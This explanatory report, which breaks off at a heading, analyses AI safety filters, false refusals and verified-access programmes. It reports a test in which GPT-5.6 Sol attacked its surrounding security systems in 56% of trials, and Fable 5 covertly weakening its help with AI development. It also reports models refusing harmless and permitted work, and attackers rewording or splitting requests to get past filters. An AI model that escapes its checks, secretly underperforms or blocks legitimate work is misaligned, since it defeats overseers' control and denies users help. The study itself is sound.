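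Parents and users continued to sue in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have not yet tested the claims in these new cases.

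The number of lawsuits can't show whether the alleged rule changes increased harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. OpenAI also released its GPT-4o model in the month of the first alleged change, and later gave ChatGPT a longer memory of past conversations. Either could have altered how ChatGPT responded to distressed users.

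Transcripts are better evidence because they record the model's answers to a particular person. Showing that a rule change made dangerous answers more common would require comparing similar conversations from before and after the change. OpenAI has the records to do this, and the lawsuits may force it to disclose some of them.

In April 2026, Google made a change to its Gemini chatbot that depends less on choosing between answering and refusing. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel that lets users contact a crisis line with one touch. Once the panel appears, the option to seek help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. An unnecessary panel does much less harm than an unnecessary refusal, so under the cost rule Google can show it at a far lower probability of danger. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini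 as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google was facing lawsuits over its chatbot. Google's announcement includes no figures on whether more people reached help.

### GPT-6 Astra's stricter safeguards

OpenAI warned about overblocking two days before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, writing that it expected the safeguards at launch to "create more friction than we ultimately intend". It planned to adjust them later. The model was the first that the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

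Astra has a second set of classifiers that watch for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue, so a false alarm can take only a few seconds to clear. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops, and they can lose several hours of work.

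OpenAI didn't publish an expected rate of interruptions with the warning. Its main evidence for the stricter filter was the large rise in refusals on its own set of cyber jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) observed that Astra still complied with 8.5% of those requests. That test contains only harmful requests, and the model's training changed along with its filters, so the result doesn't measure how much legitimate work the new filters stop.

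Another OpenAI test shows how much a model's training can matter. Researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and checked whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

If Astra behaves as well in real use as it did in the test, nearly all of the monitor's interruptions will be false alarms. As with other rare harms, a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself make the monitor too strict, and Astra may behave differently in real use.

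### Reports of harmless requests blocked by Gemini

The evidence that Google tightened Gemini's filters in 2026 comes almost entirely from users. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), from The AI Downside, an anonymous site critical of AI, attributes the change to an update to the Gemini app around 26 August. It cites complaints that the app blocked fiction and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. It also reports that the app's Google Play rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

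A fall that large suggests that something annoyed many users, but ratings don't separate the filter's effect from other causes. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reports that a new model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was released the same month. People angry about a change are also more likely to leave a review than people who barely noticed it.

Complaints about Google's other products began earlier. In the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* on Google's developer forum, users reported that from about 11 March the filter in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, had begun to erase whole answers instead of stopping partway and leaving the text in place. One said that it had blocked a scene with a baby eating ice cream. By July, users disagreed about whether the filter had become less strict. Some also reported that the Gemini app accepted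 requests that AI Studio blocked, which suggests that a separate filter was blocking them, not the model.

A user of Google's image tools gave a more precise example in *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*. From 15 July, the tool would produce a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background but not one of a smiling woman holding a notebook. The two prompts resemble a matched pair from a benchmark, except that both are harmless. If other people can reproduce the result, it is good evidence of a specific fault, but it can't show how often the fault occurs.

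The AI Downside also argues that Gemini's filters miss explicit images while blocking innocent fiction. A stricter threshold alone couldn't make one classifier worse in both ways, but stories and pictures may pass through different filters, each with its own fault. The claim about missed images rests on one user's 26 tests. The article dates that user's report to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another, and the second date is a day after the article appeared.

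Official records don't show when the filters changed. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app list new models and features from January to July but no changes to filters. They also omit the crisis panel that Google announced in April, so filters may have changed without an entry. A dated public log of filter changes would help users and researchers trace a sudden rise in refusals to its cause, and Google could keep one without revealing its thresholds.

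### Separating the filter from other causes

Companies often change a filter just after something goes wrong, which makes before-and-after comparisons misleading even if nothing else changes. Suppose Meta had tightened its bullying filter in April 2025, just after the March spike. Bullying would probably have fallen in the following months anyway, because unusual spikes tend to fade, but people would have credited the stricter filter. This effect, called regression to the mean, can also make a loosened filter look successful if the company loosens it when complaints peak.

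A comparison group helps with this and with outside events. Meta accidentally created one in 2025, because it continued to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for reports. If it published prevalence separately by age, researchers could estimate the effect of the looser filters on adults as

effect = (adults after − adults before) − (teenagers after − teenagers before)

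Suppose the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.065% to 0.090% for adults and from 0.040% to 0.050% for teenagers. A simple before-and-after comparison for adults gives an effect of 0.025 percentage points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the teenagers' rise of 0.010 points, which gives an estimate of 0.015. This method assumes that without the change, prevalence would have moved by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful if a war or an election fills adults' feeds more than teenagers'.

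Random assignment avoids this assumption. If OpenAI first updated ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users for a random half of them, reviewers could compare answers from the two versions without knowing which version had produced each one. At the rate OpenAI reported, even 1% of its users would include about 12,000 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which should be enough to detect a modest difference in the quality of answers. Deliberately keeping people on a version the company believes is more dangerous would be hard to justify, but a provider that releases an update gradually can choose at random who gets it first.

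## Rules that depend on who is asking and why

The companies in the last section mostly changed their filters for everyone. Loosening a filter this way helps attackers as well as professionals when both send the same requests. A provider can instead apply different rules to different people or settings, but protection then depends on how good its information about them is. Verified identity is fairly good information, though it is costly to collect and excludes some honest users. Users' own claims about themselves are much less reliable. In experiments, such claims sometimes made models refuse honest users, and a harmless-sounding purpose could hide a harmful one.

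### When the text isn't enough

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a request for a Mac tool that bypasses password-store prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, might use such a tool to show what an intruder could take. A thief could use it to steal cookies, which can give access to someone's accounts. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security professionals, helped.

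Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, and information about the user matters much more in some than in others:

| Class | Two examples | What information about the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion | Little, because attackers gain far more from the answer than defenders do |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; breaking out of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) | Nearly everything, because the same act is legitimate or criminal depending on who authorised it |
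| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Sometimes the decision, though most such work is defensive |
| Benign | Taking malware apart to see how it works; disaster planning | Nothing, because anyone should get an answer |

Some prohibited work has legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 because real attackers use it so often and the potential harm is high. Anthropic also blocks the high-risk dual-use class on that model for now.

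### What a claim or a credential is worth

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for help with an exploit is an attacker, and that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Under the cost rule, the filter should block the request, because the probability of harm is 0.001 and the cut-off is about 0.0001. Information about who is asking and why would have to reduce that probability about tenfold before the filter should allow the request.

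New evidence changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attacker) / P(evidence | legitimate user)

A claim to be authorised can count against the person making it, because anyone can type it and attackers have more reason to. If 80% of attackers and 40% of legitimate users make the claim, it doubles the odds of harm from about 0.001 to about 0.002.

Suppose that half of legitimate users can obtain a verified credential, but only 0.5% of attackers can. The credential divides the odds by 100, to about 0.00001, so the filter should allow the request. That result depends heavily on the vetting. If 5% of attackers could obtain the credential, the odds would be about 0.0001, which is at the cut-off.

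### Settings, written policies and history

A business that builds a product on someone else's model, often called an operator, usually gives the model instructions that apply to every conversation. A hospital could state that its users are clinicians, and a homework site could rule out whole topics. Some providers also let operators adjust filters directly. Google, for instance, has let developers set separate thresholds for categories such as harassment and dangerous content.

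Standing instructions can improve or worsen how a model handles requests. Llama 2's original instructions made it refuse far more harmless questions, while Claude.ai's instructions made Fable 5.1 handle harmful requests more safely with few extra false refusals.

An operator knows its customers better than the model's provider does. But it also wants to keep their business, and the provider can't easily check how carefully it screens them. This may be why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets approved security customers simply pass their permissions on. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires separate approval for each service. An approved firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client receives only finished work the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

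Different operators can more easily have different rules when the classifier takes a written policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI released an open model of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer supplies a policy and the text to judge, and the model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. The same classifier could therefore apply one policy for a hospital and another for a school, without the retraining that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers need.

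This flexibility requires more computation, since the classifier has to reason about every text it judges. It also makes it easier for operators to introduce untested changes, because each policy edit creates a new filter that needs its own tests.

Conversation history is harder to fake than a single sentence. If someone has spent an hour repairing their own program and then asks whether a flaw in it is exploitable, the earlier messages make a defensive purpose more likely. The same question would look more suspicious if they had earlier asked how to hide an intrusion. A patient attacker can still build up an innocent history, or split the work into harmless-looking pieces as the testers at Trajectory Labs did. Using history can also cause more false refusals, because a classifier that misreads one message may wrongly flag those that follow.

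### Do models use context well?

*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules, and whether it mattered if the rule was a bad one. In some cases the rule was legitimate, and in others the context showed that it was unjust, absurd or illegitimate:

| Type of case | Models helped, legitimate rule | Models helped, bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous knowledge needed | 7.1% | 40.4% |
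| Dangerous knowledge needed | 2.8% | 12.0% |

Context changed the models' responses in the right direction, and had much less effect when the answer itself could be dangerous, which is roughly what a provider would want. But in the ordinary cases, the models still failed to help with about 60% of requests to get round bad rules. The models also differed considerably in these cases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro helping 64.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helping 42.9%.

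A model that accepts a good reason for a request can also accept an invented one. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), AI agents combined scattered clues to identify people in anonymous data. When the prompt presented the task as ordinary analysis, no agent refused. When the prompt stated the aim of identifying people, Claude 4.5 almost never refused. GPT-5's refusal rate reached 25% in one combination of clues and wording, where its success rate fell from 90% to 65%. A user could avoid those refusals by leaving out the purpose.

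Recognising a harmful purpose doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite requests for help with misconduct, changing only one feature at a time, and tested eight models on the original and rewritten versions. When a user asked whether an action was acceptable instead of asking for help with it, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct. Part of the rise may be because declining to endorse an action is a natural answer to a question about whether it is acceptable. Even so, the 52% refusal rate on the original requests suggests that models often help with things they can recognise as wrong. Refusal rates were also 7 percentage points lower for requests presented as improving the quality of a document.

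Claims about identity have a more mixed effect. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all rejected a user's bare claim to be their developer, on the grounds that they couldn't verify it from the conversation. The study then looked for a subtler failure, in which a model makes up its own identity test, accepts the user's answers and treats the user as authorised. Results varied more at these later stages. A model can't run a meaningful identity test without access to employee records or a login system.

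Models can refuse honest professionals more often when they explain themselves, as Campbell and colleagues found with students who said they were authorised. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found a similar effect for claims of legal authority, but it was much weaker in German than in French, so the models probably hadn't learned a consistent rule about such claims. The role assigned in a prompt may also matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined persona prompts as a source of false refusals, using 15 personas and 16 small and medium-sized open models.

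Training models to believe these claims would reduce false refusals, but it would also let attackers get past the safeguards by making the same claims. The problem becomes harder when several AI agents work together, because one agent may pass on a claim without mentioning that nobody has checked it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers keep a request the same but add one of three notes, or none. The first note reports a supervisor's approval and labels the report as unverified, the second makes the same report without the label, and the third is marked as verified. Comparing how an agent responds to the first two notes shows whether leaving out the label makes it more willing to act.

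Permissions are safer when they are set outside the conversation. OpenAI attaches its trusted access to an account or a developer's project, and users of its newer models have to switch it on for each request. This way, a prompt can't grant access, and requests that don't need it still go through the standard filters.

### Trusted access in cybersecurity

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026, when it changed to three:

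| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
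| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on eligible paid plans | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised security models, and fewer refusals on general-purpose models including GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic's tiers apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, as well as any request with stated malicious intent.

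Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm seeking Red Team Access can submit one piece of public proof of its work, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also meet the tier's security rules, which include background checks and company-controlled devices.

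These checks are much better at establishing who the customer is than what a particular request is for. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the classifier doesn't receive that approval with the request. A verified tester attacking a company without permission could send the same text as one doing authorized work, so providers have to rely on monitoring and the threat of losing access to deal with that case.

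Verification also makes up for filters that aren't accurate enough. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign, but an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that the classifiers may interrupt this work for ordinary users, and offers Defense Access as the remedy. Verification takes effort for each user, while a better classifier would fix the same mistake for all of them.

Both companies keep data by default to look for misuse. Anthropic requires retention throughout its programme, except for internal use by organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement.

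### What the cyber programmes achieve

OpenAI has published one direct measure of what its tiers change. It gave models requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how many they completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
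| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing them made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI had to train another model to let approved users past those refusals. A provider that wants different rules for different people therefore has to build that difference into the model's training as well as its filters.

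OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for defensive work that this test doesn't cover, so the 2.0% doesn't mean it is useless. The test also doesn't measure how often approved users exceed their authority, so the 95.0% isn't a measure of protection.

Outside accounts of the benefits come mainly from customers whom OpenAI chose to quote. One of them, the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse in another test that included writing reports on the flaws it found. GPT-5.6 Sol, though offered in a more restricted tier, may therefore be more useful to a team that mainly needs good reports.

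### Trusted access in biology

Biologists have had to wait longer for access than security professionals, because the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter still blocked most professional research. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscription places for scientists, but these don't unlock blocked topics.

In September, Anthropic said it had set up a biology access programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment soon. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over, so the ordinary biology filter still applies to a verified penetration tester. This separation limits the harm that one stolen account or mistaken approval can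 do.

OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety controls, security and planned work, and gives approved users more detailed answers in dual-use areas. Checking institutions makes sense in biology, where dangerous work usually needs a laboratory that someone can inspect, but it means independent scientists cannot apply.

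### Delay and privacy

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions slower. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. While they wait, applicants can use a lower tier if they qualify for it. This is reasonable for planned work, but a company under attack may need help within hours, so trusted access is useful in an emergency only to those who enrolled beforehand.

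Both companies also warn that approved users can still be blocked, and OpenAI lists ambiguous requests among the causes. Professionals with a credential can therefore still run into some of the mistaken refusals that led them to apply.

The privacy objection concerns both the user's identity and the work itself. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process includes a government identity check and "know-your-customer" checks like those banks use. Many users dislike such verification. For a security firm, the provider's retention of conversations may be the more serious problem, because they can describe flaws that the firm's clients haven't fixed yet. A breach of the provider's records could expose those flaws.

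Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, but some of them can now join. The planned move to customer-controlled storage would reduce the risk of a breach at Anthropic, but individuals and small firms may not qualify.

### Who is left out

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic classifies bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, as high-risk dual use, but a bounty hunter working alone can't get Red Team Access. At OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue gets the standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lone researcher may have to choose between OpenAI's stronger model and fewer refusals.

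Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to give them access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks, because a government may be able to demand an honest researcher's login. But applicants may find it hard to challenge a rejection. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

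The companies reply that access is widening and that organisations can benefit without having access themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added organisations based in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use the models to protect their customers. This could help a hospital or a water company that has no security researchers, but it does little for an independent researcher, who needs to use the model directly.

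Trusted access can also increase refusals for people who don't have it. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 people asking for exploit help was an attacker. If 90% of the legitimate users get credentials and leave the ordinary service, about 100 of them remain for each attacker, and the probability of harm in that service rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The cost rule then supports stricter filters for everyone still using it, including people who couldn't apply for credentials because of where they live. A provider that measured refusals only among verified users would miss this.

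### Stolen and misused accounts

An account with weaker filters is more useful to a thief. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain greater control of a machine, all in one widely used operating system kernel. Someone who took over an approved account could use the model to look for similar flaws and keep them secret.

Both providers have therefore tightened their login rules. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key and lose access if they stop meeting this requirement. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access customers to use phishing-resistant logins, and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use a model. Its higher tiers limit the number of users, and a developer organisation that exceeds the limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within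 the limit. Anthropic has also hired outside companies to watch black markets for leaked credentials, in connection with its earlier practice of manually vetting the users it exempted from certain classifiers.

These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop an approved employee from misusing a legitimate login, and the vetting can go wrong. OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process, which it called its own error, and asked their owners to apply again. This inconvenienced honest users, but a fault could also admit dishonest ones without anyone complaining.

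For this reason, a provider should test its vetting the way it tests a classifier. It could hire people to apply under false identities, try to take over test accounts with approved access, and misuse approved accounts to see how quickly monitoring catches them. The share of attempts that succeed would give a rough estimate of how easily attackers can obtain a credential. In the example above, the difference between 0.5% and 5% decided whether the looser filter was justified.

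## What users report and prefer

Instead of applying for trusted access, some users blocked by a filter complain in public or switch to another model. Their complaints are good evidence of particular faults, but not of how common those faults are. Experiments give a better idea of how people react to refusals, and suggest that a provider can make refusals less unpleasant while blocking the same requests. But participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals and disliked refusals of malicious requests, so their satisfaction is a poor basis for deciding which requests to block.

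### What a complaint can show

Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report on the day Fable 5 launched. He said its filter had switched nearly every session on his account to Opus 4.8 at the first message. Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that his only message in one of those sessions was "hello!".

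Famulare's own explanation appears in Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-review software. Claude Code sends standing text with every request, including the names of any outside data tools the user has connected. One of Famulare's tools had a name that referred to the global burden of disease, and he concluded that the classifier was reacting to vocabulary like this. If he was right, rewording his messages couldn't have helped. Training the classifier on harmless requests that include such tool names would be a better fix than raising its threshold. Most benchmarks would miss this fault because they send only a prompt, with no tools attached.

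The case also gives reason to doubt users' explanations of why the filter blocked them. Claburn quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. He may have been right, but users see only their message and the block, and something else in the request could have set off the filter.

Some complaints concern blocks that the provider intended. Silicon Canals objected that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker model, but also quoted Anthropic as saying that it had deliberately blocked most biology queries. The prion complaint is therefore evidence of how the policy inconvenienced users, not of a classifier error. By contrast, another bug report in Claburn's article describes a refusal to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect", a request that no plausible policy would block. Valentina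 Palmiotti's complaint that Fable wouldn't read a blog post is harder to classify without knowing what the post contained.

A single complaint can describe both a mistaken block and an intended one. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Under Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5, fixing known flaws is benign, so by that standard the block was a mistake. But he also complains that Claude wouldn't help him check whether published attack code could be adapted against his services, which is much closer to writing exploits, something Anthropic blocks on purpose. The post doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell from it whether the September update had fixed anything.

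He had read the requirements for verified access and objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention. Instead of applying, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped him repair it. The block therefore delayed a legitimate repair and withheld only help he could get elsewhere. He argues that criminals can switch models just as easily, but that is true only for work that open models do well.

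### What complaints can't count

Claburn asked Anthropic how often Fable 5 refused requests but did not immediately get a figure. The article cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users. If all of them had used Fable 5, wrongly blocking 0.1% of them would have affected 18,000 to 30,000 people, and wrongly blocking 5% would have affected 900,000 to 1.5 million, so a few hundred angry posts would be consistent with either rate.

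The people who complain are also not typical users. Filing a report on a programming site takes technical skill, and a scientist with a large following is more likely than a patient asking about a blood test to reach a journalist. Some users may not notice the problem. Famulare described the switch to Opus 4.8 as silent, although Anthropic meant users to see a notice. Anyone who missed the notice might have blamed Fable 5 for the weaker answer.

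In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) looked at people with health questions, who rarely file bug reports. They point out that audits of medical models look for unsafe answers and not for harmless questions that go unanswered. Measuring fallback over a collection of such questions gives a rate, which can't be calculated from complaints because the total number of questions is unknown. The rate still depends on how well the collection matches what patients ask.

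Complaints, like refusal rates, can fall because people leave or stop asking. The engineer who moved to GLM 5.3 has no further blocks to report if he stays there. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled this behaviour using votes on competing answers, reasoning that refusals can affect both which model people choose and whether they send it risky prompts.

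Complaints are also one-sided, because people who get a dangerous answer have no reason to tell the provider, apart from researchers who report jailbreaks. A provider that adjusted its filter mainly in response to complaints would therefore keep loosening it. Providers can use complaints more safely by reproducing each one, finding the cause, and adding the harmless request to a permanent test set. They would still need separate tests on harmful requests.

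### Experiments on how to refuse

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States to rate eight prepared chatbot replies each, which gave 3,840 ratings. Participants used seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. The requests sounded neutral, but the researchers assigned each one a benign or malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or to turn into offensive ones.

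The replies came in five styles:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- a partial answer, which gave general information without practical detail
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best. Partial answers lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Replies that gave a reason or redirected the user fell in between, with reasons doing slightly better, especially on transparency. Whether a reply matched expectations explained much more of the variation in ratings than the assigned motive did.

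Nine language models from 2025 or earlier rarely gave partial answers of this kind. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked such answers last. OpenAI's safe-completion training has since rewarded a similar style.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether a stated reason still helps when refusals are common. Their 599 US participants each saw 18 questions with prepared responses. Depending on the group, none, two or four of these were refusals, and the rest were split equally between correct and false answers. Some groups saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Average satisfaction with the refusals, on a five-point scale, was:

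| Refusals among 18 responses | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

When refusals were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. This closed a little under a third of the gap with participants who saw no refusals, who rated their answers 3.38 on average. When refusals were more common, giving a reason raised satisfaction by only 0.18 points (the table's figures are rounded), and the gain wasn't statistically significant.

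These refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety. A safety reason may work less well because it can imply that the user has bad intentions. Zheng and colleagues tested refusals on sensitive subjects and still found that reasons helped. But each participant saw each style of refusal only once, so their study can't show whether the benefit fades with repetition.

### What people do after a real refusal

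Participants in both experiments rated prepared replies to questions they hadn't written. Votes and chat logs come from people asking their own questions, but it is harder to establish cause and effect from them.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers to their prompt. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that Pasch found ethical refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Kireyev notes that the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, and that a vote doesn't show whether someone stops using the model.

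To measure how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation, Kireyev used the randomness in how language models choose words. The same model may, by chance, refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such cases in the logs of 15 models, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts, and checked whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

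The adjustment made a large difference for some models. With Koala 13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so a provider that looked only at the raw gap would greatly overestimate how many users leave because of refusals.

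The effect of a refusal also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample where risky prompts were more common. Both datasets come from research-oriented sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary chat service.

Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate for Llama 2 13B. The model refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were too predictable to leave many comparable answers. A separate classifier would pose the same problem if it always gave identical text the same score. Its provider could instead compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with those whose requests scored just below it, since the two groups should be very similar apart from the block.

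### Changing the wording but not the boundary

If explaining a refusal makes it easier to accept, a provider can add an explanation without answering any more of the requests it considers dangerous. This is simplest when a separate classifier blocks requests, because the provider writes the notice that users see and can edit it without retraining anything.

Changing how refusals are worded is harder when the model writes them itself. In Kim and Kim's experiments, small models trained on differently worded refusals also differed in which requests they refused. A provider that retrains a model to refuse more politely therefore has to test again how well it protects against serious harm.

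A reason can also help attackers if it is too specific. Willison quotes Anthropic's promise that developers would get a reason with each flagged request. Naming a broad category, such as biology, tells a scientist which access programme to look for without revealing the phrase that triggered the block, which an attacker could then change.

Giving users more control involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This helps honest users clarify badly worded questions but also allows attackers to keep trying new wordings. Anthropic charges for some early blocks, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. The charge applies only to the categories that it says had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which should limit how often honest users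 are charged for mistaken blocks.

Partial answers did best in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but they give users information that a reworded refusal would not. Even general information could help someone with a harmful aim, so experts would have to check what the new answers reveal. The researchers screened their partial answers for harmful content, and the requests they tested concerned subjects such as offensive language and privacy, not weapons.

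Their partial answers were also deliberately vague and never indicated that anything was missing. Participants rated the answers immediately and didn't have to rely on them. Users reacted very differently when they learned that Fable 5 would secretly weaken its help with frontier AI development. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics think a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't.

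A partial answer that states what it leaves out would meet that objection, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one. The closest responses they tested were redirections, which made clear that the request was being declined. Participants liked these less than the vague answers. Stating the limit may therefore reduce satisfaction somewhat, but it lets users know that they need to look elsewhere.

Better-worded refusals probably do the least for people who are blocked most often, since giving a reason helped little once refusals were common. For someone in Famulare's position, a kinder notice can't replace a more accurate classifier or an access programme that works.

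A provider can test new wording for its refusal notices more easily than a looser filter, because the test only involves requests it has already blocked and so doesn't give anyone a dangerous answer. It can randomly assign the users who made those requests to see different notices. It should also have its red team test each notice, in case one makes the filter easier to get around.

### What satisfaction leaves out

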